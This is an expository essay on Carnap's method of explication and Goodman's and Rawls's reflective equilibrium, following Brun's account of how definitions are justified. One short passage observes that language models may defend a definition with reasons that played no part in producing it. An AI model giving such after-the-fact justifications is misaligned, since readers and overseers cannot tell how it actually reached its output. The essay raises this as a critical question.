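# Reflective equilibrium as a standard for judging definitions, including definitions written by AI systems

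## What is explication, and what is reflective equilibrium?

Explication means replacing an inexact concept with an explicitly characterised one for a theoretical purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named the method in the 1940s and set it out most fully in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explication is also common outside philosophy. Mineralogists explicate hardness through scratching tests, economists explicate poverty and work, and in 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" under which Pluto no longer counts as one.

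Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's judgments about a subject agree with the general principles that account for them, after the person has revised each in light of the other. John Rawls introduced the phrase in a 1971 book on justice. Explication developed in a different part of philosophy, but reflective equilibrium is relevant to it because someone who replaces a concept has to say why the replacement is a good one, and Carnap's method leaves much of that to judgment.

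### Fish and piscis

Explication replaces an existing concept, called the explicandum, with a new one, called the explicatum. Carnap's standard example is the everyday concept *fish*, which works well for a fishmonger but badly for biological theory. Biologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap calls *piscis* and characterises, with some simplification, as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) uses this example throughout its reconstruction of the method.

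Whales fell under the old concept and do not fall under the new one. This may not seem odd today, because ordinary speech has adopted the biologists' usage, but whales were once clear cases of fish. An explication may therefore overturn settled classifications as well as decide doubtful ones. The new concept, *piscis*, replaces the old one only in some contexts, and shoppers at a fish market can keep using the old one. An explication also doesn't have to introduce a new word. Brun treats a concept as a term together with the rules for its use, so one word can express two concepts, an older one with loose rules and a newer one with stricter rules.

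Explication has two steps. The first is to clarify the explicandum by settling which use of a term is at issue. "Fish", for example, is also the name of a sign of the zodiac, and the logician Alfred Tarski explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not in "true friend". Because the old concept is inexact, nobody can define it exactly at this stage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists the informal means Carnap had in mind instead, including examples, counterexamples and synonyms. The second step is to introduce the explicatum by laying down explicit rules for the new concept in the vocabulary of the theory it will join (for *piscis*, biology). A definition is the ideal way to do this, though Carnap also accepted less strict ways.

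### Carnap's four criteria

Since the explicandum is inexact, no explicatum can be the correct one, but several may be adequate, some more than others. Carnap gives four criteria for comparing them, all matters of degree: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

Similarity requires that people be able to use the new concept, the explicatum, in most of the cases in which they have used the old one, the explicandum, though Carnap adds that "considerable differences are permitted". On Brun's reading, the explicatum must preserve the function of the explicandum in the contexts that matter for the purpose at hand, and those contexts differ from one task to the next. Brun shows that the two concepts need not apply to nearly the same things, and his best evidence comes from arithmetic. Ernst Zermelo identified the number two with the set {{∅}}, and John von Neumann identified it with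 {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set. These are different sets, so the original number two cannot be both of them, yet Carnap counts different explications of the number two among his examples.

Carnap wrote that exactness requires the explicatum to be more precise than the explicandum, and most commentators accept this. Brun rejects the requirement because Carnap's own example is evidence against it. *Piscis* improves on *fish* by drawing the boundary in a different place, and it would still be the better concept for biologists if its boundary were just as blurred. Brun therefore requires only that the explicatum be no vaguer than the explicandum. He also requires that its rules be unambiguous and not lead to contradictions, and neither of these conditions can be traded off.

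A fruitful concept figures in many general statements, such as empirical laws or, for logical concepts, theorems. If whales count as fish, every generalisation about how fish breathe, keep warm or feed their young needs an exception. *Piscis* removes the exception, and this gain justifies the loss in similarity. The criterion is imprecise, however, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Carnap gives no way of counting general statements, and trivial rewording can turn one law into any number of laws.

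Simplicity covers both the form of the definition and the form of the laws in which the new concept appears. Carnap ranks it lowest and uses it to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three criteria.

No formula combines these criteria into a verdict, so applying them takes judgment. Brun's worked example is the hardness scale of the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs. An adequate replacement for "harder than" should rank diamond above most other minerals, should never rank two minerals each above the other, and should cover all minerals while remaining easy to apply. The proposed explicatum is that one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark. A known defect is that some minerals resist scratching better on one face than on another. Brun judges that the wide scope and ease of use outweigh this defect. That seems right for identifying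 minerals in the field, but someone with a different purpose could reasonably weigh the same facts the other way.

### Why an explication is not a definition

Describing all this as defining "fish" is a natural mistake that affects how one should argue about the result.

A definition has two parts, the expression being defined and the expression that defines it. A definition that reports existing usage, as a dictionary does, is true or false. For example, "A fish is a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" is false as a report of everyday usage before biologists changed it, because people also called whales fish, and whales are warm-blooded. A definition that stipulates a usage expresses a decision, so it can only be more or less useful. An explication has three parts: the explicandum (here *fish*), the explicatum (*piscis*), and a characterisation of the explicatum. The characterisation is often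 a definition, in which case it stipulates what the new concept means. Carnap's definition makes *piscis* equivalent to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". *Piscis* has to be similar to *fish* but not equivalent to it, and in this case equivalence isn't even wanted. Whales are therefore a counterexample to the report about the word "fish" but not to the explication. To attack the explication, a critic would have to show that *piscis* works badly in biology, or that it no longer serves a purpose for which people needed *fish*.

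Some textbooks offer a compromise, the "precising" definition, which is supposed to both report a usage and sharpen it. Brun's example is the rule that a person is an adult if and only if she has reached the age of 18. If the rule is a stipulation, every 18-year-old is an adult. If it is a report of ordinary usage, some 18-year-olds may not be adults. The word "adult" therefore cannot have the same meaning in both roles, so the definition involves two concepts and has the three-part structure of an explication.

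If the new concept is stipulated, it may be a different topic under an old name. Peter Strawson raised this objection against Carnap in 1963. He wrote that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject and does not solve the philosophical problem that the everyday concept raised. Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, that many such problems arise from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary language, and that a more precise language exposes the confusion. Brun agrees with Strawson where the everyday concept is itself the object of study, since replacing it does not amount to studying it. Otherwise, he thinks the objection has to be judged case by case. Biologists, for example, have explications of *berry* that include aubergines and bananas and exclude strawberries, which would be absurd in a cookery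 book but is unobjectionable in botany.

Strawson's objection does establish that stipulation justifies nothing. A person who proposes an explicatum must give reasons for abandoning certain old judgments and keeping others, and for thinking that the change improves the theory enough to be justified.

### Judgments and principles in agreement

Reflective equilibrium is an account of what such reasons can look like when there is no self-evident starting point. Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher who worked on explication at about the same time as Carnap, described the idea in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) without using the name. He was writing about rules of inference, which determine what conclusions people may draw from given premises. People amend a rule if it allows an inference they are unwilling to draw, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to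 amend. The rules and the inferences are justified by their agreement with each other.

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, credits Goodman in a footnote and applies the same procedure to justice. He imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, their talents or their wealth, and asks how to describe the conditions of that choice. He works "from both ends", starting with a description based on weak and widely shared conditions, then comparing the principles that follow from it with convictions already held, such as the conviction that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Where they clash, one can change the description, and with it the principles, or withdraw the conviction. Even the firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points". People have little confidence in their views on other matters, such as the right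 distribution of wealth, and the principles may supply an answer that their convictions don't.

Rawls uses "considered judgments" to mean the judgments a person makes when well informed, calm and without a stake in the outcome. Others include more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes David Lewis, who regarded both intuitions and philosophical theories as opinions, some particular and some general, and thought the aim was to bring them all into equilibrium. The broader word "commitment" suits definitions better. A commitment is a claim on the topic that a person or system accepts, whether particular or general, stated or unstated. "Trout are fish" and "animals that share a physiology belong in one class" are both commitments. Initial commitments are those in place before any adjustment begins. Principles, by contrast, are the systematic statements that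 someone puts forward to account for the commitments. A proposed definition is a principle.

To apply these terms to the fish example, suppose a naturalist begins with the commitments that trout, herring and whales are fish, and tries out the definition "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". Trout and herring fit it, but whales do not. She can drop "cold-blooded" and keep whales as fish, or keep the definition and withdraw her commitment about whales. The three commitments alone do not settle the choice. It depends on how well each option fits with everything else she accepts about animals and about what a biological classification is for.

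### The process, the state, and how much they take in

"Reflective equilibrium" can refer to a state of agreement or to the process of working towards it, and one can occur without the other. Some writers call the process the method of reflective equilibrium, but "the process of adjustment" is clearer. For Rawls, the state is an equilibrium because principles and judgments coincide, and it is reflective because the person knows which principles the judgments conform to and where those principles come from. He adds that the state need not be stable, since a new case or argument can upset it and restart the adjustment.

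A person could also bring her commitments into agreement without much reflection, for example by dropping any that conflicted with the rest. Catherine Elgin warns that the mutual support of a set of claims may come from "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". The finished set would look the same as one reached by careful reflection. For this reason, defenders of reflective equilibrium such as T. M. Scanlon say that much of the justification comes from the process, that is, from what a person learned about her judgments and why she changed them.

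A reflective equilibrium can be narrow or wide. In a narrow one, principles match a person's initial commitments on the topic, with only small corrections to smooth out irregularities. A wide one also requires support from background theories, meaning accepted views on neighbouring subjects. The person must consider a broad range of rival principles, along with the arguments for and against them, and be prepared to make large changes. According to *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, the distinction is only implicit in *A Theory of Justice*, and Rawls made it explicit in a later paper. A naturalist who sought only a narrow equilibrium would probably tidy up the everyday concept of fish and still count whales as fish, because the reason to exclude them comes from physiology, a background theory.

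Rawls and most of his successors endorse the wide version of reflective equilibrium, but nobody can attain it in its pure form. Doing so would require surveying every plausible principle and every relevant argument, and Rawls doubted that anyone could complete such a survey. In practice, people compare only a few leading candidates.

### Two questions

A definition defended in this way raises two questions. The first is whether mutual adjustment gives the definition a justification that other people can check. They can check whether the final claims agree, but they can check the reasons for each revision only if someone recorded them. The second is whether the result merely reflects the starting point. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief is no evidence that the belief deserves it, and Rawls conceded that people's initial judgments, and the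 course their reflection happens to take, may affect where they end up.

Both questions become pressing when AI systems propose definitions. A language model can define a disputed concept and fluently defend the definition on request, but its initial commitments come from its training and the wording of the request, and usually nobody has written them down. The defence may also give reasons that played no part in producing the definition, so a reader can find the defence coherent and still not know how the system reached the definition, or whether different initial commitments would have led to a different one.

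## Why replace a sequence of steps with mutual adjustment?

Carnap described explication as a sequence of two steps, clarifying the old concept and then introducing the new one. Brun (2017), in *Conceptual re-engineering*, argues that this description leaves out too much, and that repairing it leads to the mutual adjustment Goodman described. Part of his argument is about what Goodman took himself to be doing, but most of it is about how the elements of explication reappear in reflective equilibrium. His case has to depend mainly on this second part, because methods with a common origin can still differ.

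### Concepts come in groups

Carnap's instructions deal with one explicandum and one explicatum at a time. In practice nobody can replace just one concept, because the rules for the new concept have to use other concepts, and those may need replacing too. Brun gives an example from Scanlon, for whom blaming someone means judging that person blameworthy and regarding one's relationship with them as changed in a way that fits the judgment. This helps only a reader who knows what "blameworthy" means, so Scanlon first explicates that concept by saying that an action makes a person blameworthy if it reveals an attitude that damages the relations others can have with that person. In Carnap's own example, temperature replaces *warm*, *cold*, *warmer* and *colder* together, and the replacements have to fit one another as the old concepts did, so that if one cup is warmer than another, the other is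 colder.

Carnap's criteria, too, apply mostly to groups of concepts. *Piscis* is only as exact as "cold-blooded" and "vertebrate" are. Its fruitfulness depends on the laws it appears in, which also contain other concepts. Scope and explanatory power are primarily properties of theories, and a single concept has them only through the theories that use it.

Sometimes the theory that a new concept is supposed to fit into doesn't exist yet. A logician who wants to explicate "valid inference" writes the logic herself, and the definition of validity is part of it. Carnap worked this way too. His explication of *estimate* in *Logical Foundations of Probability* depends on his explication of *probability*, and in an earlier book he wanted an explication of necessary truth that he could then use to explicate entailment and factual truth. Brun is therefore objecting to Carnap's instructions, not his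 practice, because the instructions contain no method for replacing a system of concepts.

### When a later step undoes an earlier one

The fixed order of the steps causes a separate difficulty. Someone who tries to introduce an explicatum may discover that the explicandum is still ambiguous, or that no concept can meet all the conditions she has set. In either case, she has to return to an earlier step.

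This happened to Carnap in 1953, when he and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel were trying to explicate the amount of information in a statement. They discussed two conditions that both look reasonable. According to the first, the information in "A and B" equals the information in A plus the information in B if and only if A and B have no factual consequences in common. Otherwise, presumably, one would count the common part twice. According to the second, this equality holds whenever A and B are basic statements that have no bearing on each other, such as "this ball is red" and "that box is heavy".

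No concept can meet both conditions. "This ball is red" and "that box is heavy" both imply "this ball is red or that box is heavy". Because the two statements share this factual consequence, the first condition forbids adding their amounts of information, while the second requires it. Bar-Hillel and Carnap argued that "amount of information" therefore needs two explicata. They probably could not have discovered this by clarifying ordinary talk about information beforehand, since the conflict appears only when one states both conditions exactly and tries to satisfy them together.

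A finished explication can also change the concept it started from. Many people now understand "warmer than" to mean "having a higher temperature than". Sometimes this change is intended. Peter Singer, for example, argues for a concept of moral standing that includes non-human animals, and he wants people to adopt it in everyday speech as well as in ethical theory.

Carnap mentions such effects in passing. A. W. Carus, a historian of his philosophy, reads him as working towards a "dialectical" method in which ordinary and constructed languages influence each other. But Carus accepts that Carnap never spelled this method out, and Brun's criticism applies only to Carnap's explicit account.

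### Preserving structure

Goodman addressed the neglect of systems in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), where he calls his version of explication "constructional definition". He begins by arguing against the idea that the old and new concepts must apply to some of the same things. In geometry, one can define a point as a pair of intersecting lines or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains with reference to Alfred North Whitehead, as an infinite set of concentric spheres that converge. A pair of lines is not a set of spheres, and a point as people ordinarily think of it is neither. The three concepts therefore have no overlap in extension (the things to which a concept applies), yet either definition serves geometry well. The two set-theoretic versions of the number two are similar.

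For Goodman, a good definition has to preserve structure. His standard, extensional isomorphism, requires a function that assigns each object in the extensions of the old concepts its own object in the extensions of the new ones, so that the properties and relations of the old concepts carry over to their replacements. This is weaker than isomorphism in mathematics, because some objects on the new side may have no counterpart on the old side.

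For example, many pairs of lines cross at any point of a plane, so let each point correspond to the pair formed by the vertical and horizontal lines through it. Different points then correspond to different pairs. "To the left of" must now relate pairs of lines instead of points, so we can define one pair as to the left of another if its vertical line is further left. "To the right of" must then be the converse, so whenever one pair is to the left of a second, the second must be to the right of the first. Every pair must coincide with itself, and if one pair coincides with a second, the second must coincide with the first. If the second also coincides with a third, the first must coincide with the third. Any definitions that preserve all this are acceptable.

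When the standard is applied to a single concept, almost any collection of the right size meets it. The standard is harder to meet when definitions depend on one another. If someone defines points as pairs of lines, "to the left of" has to be a relation between such pairs, and this restricts how "to the right of" can be defined. An early definition may even leave no acceptable choice for a later one, in which case the author has to revise the earlier one. Goodman therefore applied the standard to all the definitions of a system at once.

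### The original explicandum and the adjusted one

Extensional isomorphism cannot hold between *fish* and *piscis*. The new concept, *piscis*, excludes whales, so there are more fish than pisces, and no function can assign every fish its own piscis. Yet *piscis* is a standard example of a good explication, and Goodman himself used the case of whales in his 1941 dissertation. Brun concludes that the standard must apply somewhere else, and he distinguishes two versions of the explicandum so that it can.

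The original explicandum is the everyday concept of fish, which includes whales. The adjusted explicandum is a corrected version, *fish* in a biological sense that excludes mammals. The explicatum is still *piscis*. Adjusting the explicandum changes which things fall under the concept. Replacing the adjusted explicandum with the explicatum preserves the structure but may exchange all the objects, as when pairs of lines replace points.

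Carnap's criterion of similarity therefore has two requirements. The adjusted explicandum should still apply to many of the things the original applied to, since a complete change of extension would change the subject. Brun doubts that anyone could state a precise rule for how much overlap is enough. The explicatum must preserve the structure of the adjusted explicandum, but the two need not have any members in common. Brun also uses this distinction to explain why Carnap's remarks on similarity vary. In 1950, Carnap was thinking mainly about which cases a concept should cover, and he tended to explain similarity by overlapping extensions. In later replies to his critics, he was thinking mainly about replacement, and he let the required similarity depend on the purpose.

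The distinction also separates two ways people can arrive at different definitions. A geometer who defines points using pairs of lines and another who uses spheres may agree completely about points, and their choice makes no difference to the geometry. Two naturalists who disagree about whales, by contrast, disagree about the adjusted explicandum itself, so each should give the other reasons for their view.

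Goodman never drew this distinction openly. Brun infers it from Goodman's use of "definiendum" (the thing to be defined), which at first refers to the everyday concept and later to the adjusted one. Brun also cites a footnote in a later edition, where Goodman says he starts from ordinary usage "trimmed and patched in various ways for various purposes". The reading is charitable, but without it Goodman's standard would rule out many ordinary explications, including every one that improves a concept by excluding things it used to cover.

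*The Structure of Appearance* barely explains how to trim and patch the explicandum. This can hardly be done first, because anyone who could specify the adjusted explicandum exactly at the outset would already have solved most of the problem. People usually propose a definition, look at what it includes and excludes, and only then decide whether they can accept the change.

### Reflective equilibrium as a theory of definition

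Goodman described this back-and-forth in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, in a discussion of rules and inferences that philosophers now read as the first statement of reflective equilibrium. He regarded it as a contribution to the theory of definition. He writes that finding rules to separate valid from invalid inductive inferences is much like defining any term that already has an established usage. In both tasks, "the usage informs the definition, which in turn guides extension of the usage". A footnote a few lines later refers to his theory of definition in *The Structure of Appearance*. Brun finds that almost nobody has noticed this link, and he points out that it appears in the section after the one everybody quotes. Goodman already called what he was doing "definition", which explains why the name "reflective equilibrium" came only with Rawls, almost twenty years later.

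The evidence connecting Goodman with Carnap's explication is more indirect. Neither of Goodman's two books explicitly relates his theory to the method Carnap set out in 1950, and Brun can only surmise that everyone involved thought the relation obvious. But Goodman first developed his theory of definition while criticising an earlier book of Carnap's, and he sometimes calls his definitions "explicative". Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science close to Carnap, noted the connection in 1953, and Carnap himself identified Goodman's definitions with explications in 1963. This is good evidence that all three saw a common project. Whether the project also had a common method depends on how adjustment works when applied to a concept.

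### A worked example: valid inference

Brun's example is the concept of valid inference, which was also Goodman's subject. Roughly, an inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The explicandum is this concept as people apply it when they accept some inferences and reject others. The explicatum is validity as a system of logic defines it. In the rules below, φ, ψ and χ stand for any sentences, "→" for "if ... then", "∧" for "and", and "¬" for "not".

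The process can start from a case that nobody disputes. If Aristotle visited Persia, he visited Asia; he did visit Persia; therefore he visited Asia. A logician can account for this judgment with the rule called modus ponens:

from φ → ψ and φ, infer ψ.

The judgment and the rule agree, so neither has to change.

Suppose the logician now considers a rule that looks rather similar, denying the antecedent:

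from φ → ψ and ¬φ, infer ¬ψ.

To test the rule, she looks for an inference of this form that she would reject, and finds this one: "If Aristotle lived before Socrates, he lived in antiquity. He did not live before Socrates. Therefore, he did not live in antiquity." Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. She won't give up her judgment that this inference is invalid, so she drops the rule.

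The hard case is strengthening the antecedent, a rule of classical logic:

from φ → ψ, infer (φ ∧ χ) → ψ.

Strengthening the antecedent, the rule that derives (φ ∧ χ) → ψ from φ → ψ, permits this inference: if I put sugar in my tea, the tea will taste fine; therefore, if I put sugar and diesel oil in my tea, the tea will taste fine. Most people would call this invalid, but the rule is much harder to drop than denying the antecedent. Classical logic treats "if" as the material conditional, which makes φ → ψ false only when φ is true and ψ is false. Under that definition the rule cannot fail, because whenever φ → ψ is true and φ and χ are both true, ψ is true as well. The same short definition correctly makes modus ponens valid and denying the antecedent invalid.

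One way to restore agreement is to withdraw the judgment and accept the inference about the tea as valid. A defender of classical logic can point out that the inference never leads from a truth to a falsehood when "if" is read as the material conditional. If I add both sugar and diesel oil and the tea tastes disgusting, then I did add sugar and the tea did not taste fine, so the premise was false as well as the conclusion. Accepting the inference allows a simple and uniform treatment of "if" sentences, and Brun counts gains of this kind as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to revise a commitment. But it also means that many speakers were wrong about an inference they had thought plainly bad.

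The other way is to keep the judgment and reject the rule. The logician then has to replace the material conditional with another theory of "if". She might, for example, take the situations where the first part of an "if" sentence is true, pick out those most like the actual situation, and check whether the second part is true in them. When I sugar my tea in the situations most like the actual one, I don't add diesel oil, so the premise can be true and the conclusion false. The new theory fits the judgment about the tea, but it is more complicated, and she has to recheck modus ponens and every other rule for "if".

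One can also keep both the judgment and the rule by denying that "→" adequately represents the English "if" in this sentence. The inference about the tea is then no longer an instance of the rule. Brun observes that this question of translation arises whenever someone uses an ordinary-language inference to test a formal rule, and that Goodman does not deal with it systematically. The drawback is that a logic that excludes such sentences covers less of what people say with "if".

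All three options end in agreement, so requiring agreement gives no reason to choose one over the others. When Goodman appeals to what people are unwilling to amend, he assumes that commitments and principles carry some weight, but he does not explain where that weight comes from.

The example also contains the parts of explication. People's initial judgments about inferences characterise the original explicandum, and the rules of the finished logic determine the explicatum. The judgments that remain once everything agrees characterise the adjusted explicandum, which counts the inference about the tea as valid if the logician took the first option and as invalid if she took either of the others. Nobody could have specified the adjusted explicandum in advance, because it depends on which revisions she chose.

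This also affects what the process can justify. For Carnap, a successful explication gives people a reason to stop using the explicandum for a certain purpose. Goodman makes the stronger claim that agreement between rules and judgments justifies both. His claim makes sense only for the judgments that result from the process, since the process may have overturned some of the initial ones.

Testing rules one at a time is a simplification, because rules that look harmless separately can be disastrous together. The logician Arthur Prior showed this with an invented connective, "tonk", which has two rules. One may infer "A tonk B" from any sentence A, and one may infer B from "A tonk B". The first rule resembles a familiar rule for "or" and the second a familiar rule for "and", but together they let one infer any sentence from any other. Most valid inferences also take several rules to prove,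 so a bad result may not show which rule is at fault. Agreement therefore has to hold between a whole set of commitments and a whole system of principles.

Brun leaves the exact nature of agreement open, but suggests that it requires at least that the commitments and the principles each be consistent, and that the commitments follow from the principles. He does not require the principles to license exactly the inferences that people accept. That would disqualify propositional logic, which ignores "all" and "some" and so covers only part of what people accept. His weaker requirement may not avoid this problem, since a commitment that depends on "all" does not follow from propositional logic either. The requirement would probably have to apply only to commitments on matters that the theory is supposed to cover.

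### Practice and theory

Goodman described the adjustment as one between particular inferences and general rules, and repeated this in an interview late in his life. But as Rawls pointed out, people also have general commitments. Almost anyone would accept, without first checking instances, that every inference from "A and B" to A is valid.

Brun distinguishes commitments, which belong to a practice, from principles, which belong to a theory. Commitments show how people already use the concept being revised, and principles determine the concept meant to replace it. The same claim can play both roles. Modus ponens, for example, is a rule in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. People also bring to logic the commitment that all inferences of that form are valid, and classical logic can be in equilibrium only with a set of commitments that includes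 this one.

A practice includes implicit commitments as well as explicit verdicts. Someone who turns down a shark steak by saying "I don't eat fish" expresses a commitment to sharks being fish, although she has said nothing about sharks. Someone who treats a conclusion as settled once she has accepted the premises is committed to the inference being valid. But someone who quotes an inference as an example of bad style has no commitment either way, so the quotation is irrelevant to the rules.

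The correction affects what can count against a proposed definition. If commitments had to be particular, a critic of *piscis* could appeal only to individual animals, such as this whale or that trout. A general conviction, such as the view that animals with the same physiology belong in one class, would count only through the cases that fall under it. If the contrast is between practice and theory, the critic can appeal to the general conviction directly, and the definition's defender must accommodate it or explain why she rejects it.

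### One method or two?

According to Brun, Jennifer Nagel argued in 2007 that explication and reflective equilibrium differ fundamentally, because explication runs in one direction and reflective equilibrium in both. Brun replies that this overstates the difference. Explicators also have to go back and revise earlier steps, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel did, so he sees reflective equilibrium, which allows for such revision, as a further development of explication.

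In a 2017 chapter, Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Leon Geerdink also treat explication and reflective equilibrium as distinct methods and suggest that reflective equilibrium is more conservative. Brun replies that in his version of reflective equilibrium, the demand to respect initial commitments is Carnap's criterion of similarity in a new setting, so his version is in principle no more conservative than explication.

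Both replies rely on a version of reflective equilibrium that Goodman did not write down. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* explicitly requires only agreement and mentions theoretical gains incidentally. Brun adds two conditions from Carnap, respect for initial commitments and attention to theoretical virtues. A reader can therefore still find two different methods in Carnap's and Goodman's texts. The claim of continuity is more convincing as a proposal for combining the methods, since each supplies something the other lacks. Without Carnap's criteria, a person could reach agreement by writing down all her judgments and calling the list a theory. She also needs a process of adjustment to decide what to do when Carnap's criteria conflict.

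Even if the proposal is right, one practical difference remains. Someone who follows Carnap's two steps leaves a short record of a clarified explicandum, a list of conditions and a definition. Mutual adjustment can change all of these along the way, and the finished system may not show which of them were revised. For example, a student could work through a classical logic textbook that lists strengthening the antecedent among its theorems without learning that the rule had conflicted with judgments about cases like the cup of tea.

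## When does a definition pass the test?

Agreement between a person's judgments and her theory is too weak a test on its own. She could call a list of her judgments a theory, or pick a theory at random and accept whatever follows from it. Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, rules out both by requiring her to respect her initial commitments and consider theoretical virtues.

Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, develop a fuller standard from the work of Elgin, who defends reflective equilibrium as a general theory of justification. It has these conditions:

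1. The commitments and the principles agree.
2. The resulting commitments respect the initial ones, which means that someone can explain the revisions and that the result still concerns the same subject.
3. The principles have the theoretical virtues that the project needs.
4. Background theories support the commitments and the principles.
5. Some of the resulting commitments have independent credibility, meaning support that does not come from their fit with the rest.

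Baumberger and Brun count four conditions because they treat support from background theories as part of agreement. Agreement requires consistency, which a position either has or lacks, but otherwise a position can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

A definition cannot meet these conditions by itself, because it is only one principle in a theory. For example, the philosopher Sally Haslanger proposed defining a woman, roughly, as a person whom others systematically subordinate because they perceive her as having female reproductive capacities. She recommends the definition for feminist theories that aim to fight injustice, but she does not build one around it. On Brun's view, nobody can properly assess the definition until someone builds such a theory.

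### Agreement and background theories

Commitments have to follow from the principles, but Baumberger and Brun understand "follow" broadly. They include reasoning that further information could overturn, such as the step from "breaking promises is generally wrong" to a verdict on one broken promise. They also do not expect a person to hold an independent conviction about every part of the theory. For example, a logician needs rules for which strings of symbols count as formulas, but it would be odd for her to adjust them to fit an earlier opinion about what a formula is.

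Applying a principle to a case almost always requires factual beliefs. The definition "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" excludes whales only for someone who also believes that whales are warm-blooded. A principle that used to fit can therefore stop fitting when such beliefs change. *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) describes an example from Manuel Cordes. British law used to bar courts from reopening a case after an acquittal. DNA testing then made it possible to show that an acquitted person was guilty. The rule now conflicted with people's convictions about such cases, and lawmakers ended the absolute bar.

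Background theories can count against a position even when its parts fit together. Suppose a theorist of rational choice sees nothing wrong with a man who prefers apples to prunes, prunes to pears and pears to apples. A theory of rational action gives her a reason to reconsider. If the man has an apple, he will pay a little to swap it for a pear, again to swap the pear for a prune, and again to swap the prune for an apple. He ends up with the fruit he started with and less money.

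Background theories also need justification, which Baumberger and Brun say comes from another reflective equilibrium about those theories. Within a single inquiry, the theorist mostly takes them for granted because she cannot examine everything at once, but she may revise them if they create serious enough problems.

### Independent credibility

Goodman, Elgin and the philosopher Israel Scheffler all hold that agreement among commitments can increase their credibility but cannot create it. Two witnesses who describe the same getaway car support each other if each had some chance of seeing it, but not if both were guessing. Similarly, some of the commitments in a finished position must have support from a source such as observation, memory or testimony.

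Independent credibility differs from initial credibility, though the two often coincide. If the naturalist dissects a whale halfway through her inquiry and finds lungs, her new commitment that whales have lungs is independently credible but was not an initial one. Conversely, an initial commitment loses its credibility if its source turns out to be unreliable.

This condition separates reflective equilibrium from coherentism, the view that mutual support is enough to justify a set of beliefs. Elgin accepts that it makes her theory a weak form of foundationalism, in which some commitments have support of their own but never enough to justify them without the rest. How much independent support they need is unsettled. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, assume that agreement, perhaps together with theoretical virtues, can raise modest credibility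 to the level justification requires. They do not prove this, and they regard it as a question for formal work. Another open question is whether independent credibility can rescue someone who starts from bad commitments.

### Respecting commitments while improving the theory

According to Baumberger and Brun, theoretical virtues are a reason to revise even consistent initial commitments, because everyday commitments are seldom simple, precise or explanatory enough for the purpose at hand.

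The purpose also determines which virtues matter. Baumberger and Brun compare two computer models of social segregation. A researcher who wants to understand the basic mechanism needs a simple model that applies to many places, and can accept that it predicts none of them in detail, while a researcher who wants to forecast segregation in one area needs precise results, even if the model becomes very complicated. A definition of "segregated" that suits one project could easily be useless for the other. People may also change these goals as they work, for instance by deciding to give up some precision in exchange for a few simple principles.

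Existing commitments have the opposite effect. Baumberger and Brun call the relevant ones "input commitments", meaning a person's initial commitments plus any she later acquires from sources such as observation or testimony. They exclude commitments she adopts only because the theory under construction implies them, since the theory would otherwise supply its own evidence. Suppose a naturalist defines fish as cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates and, for that reason alone, accepts that whales are not fish. She cannot then cite her new opinion of whales to show that the definition is still about fish.

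To respect her input commitments, a person has to be able to explain the changes she makes to them. She does not have to keep a minimum share of them or make as few changes as possible. Sometimes she can show what misled her. If she once thought whales were fish, she can point out that they have the shape and habitat of fish. Elgin asks that the finished position show why the earlier commitments "seemed as reasonable as they did when they did". In other cases the commitment was weak to begin with, or the theory gained enough to outweigh the loss. In Brun's example, a theorist of democracy who weakly holds that all and only citizens should have the right to vote might give up this view for the more systematic principle that everyone subject to a state's laws should have a say in making them.

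"Equilibrium" here therefore means both that the commitments match the principles and that the whole position balances staying close to the input commitments against achieving the theoretical virtues.

### What Carnap's criteria do not test

Respect for input commitments replaces Carnap's criterion of similarity. The theoretical virtues cover his other three criteria, as well as qualities that matter only in some fields, such as decidability, which logicians value. A theory is decidable if a mechanical procedure can settle every question of validity in it.

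Respect is a different test from similarity, which compares how people use two concepts. A definition of "fish" that excluded only herring would be very similar to the everyday concept, but it would fail the test of respect if no one could give a reason for the exclusion.

The remaining conditions have no counterpart on Carnap's list. A biologist could introduce *piscis*, find that it does well on all four criteria, and continue to treat whales as fish in the rest of her work. Carnap's criteria would not reveal the problem, because they apply only to the new concept. The requirement of agreement would, because her commitments conflict with her definition. Carnap's list also gives little help in deciding whether to believe the theory. A fruitful concept figures in many laws, but applying this criterion seems to take those laws for granted. The conditions on background theories and independent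 credibility address what supports the laws.

Like Carnap's list, the longer one doesn't specify how much each condition should count. Baumberger and Brun reject any rule limiting revision to a fixed percentage of the commitments, since the right limit depends on the subject and the purpose. They also doubt that anyone can set the weights beforehand. A person may know from the start not to sacrifice much precision for simplicity, but she learns how much is too much only when she faces particular choices.

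Baumberger and Brun think that often the only way to tell whether a position meets the conditions is to reconstruct a series of adjustments that leads to it and defend each trade-off. The series need not be the one the person actually followed. They allow temporary setbacks, because a theorist who accepts only improvements may get stuck with a mediocre theory when reaching a better one would mean making it worse first. They ask only that each step be reasonable given the goal. This requirement is loose enough that two careful people could agree on everything a definition includes and implies, and still disagree about whether it passes.

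### Does a new definition change the subject?

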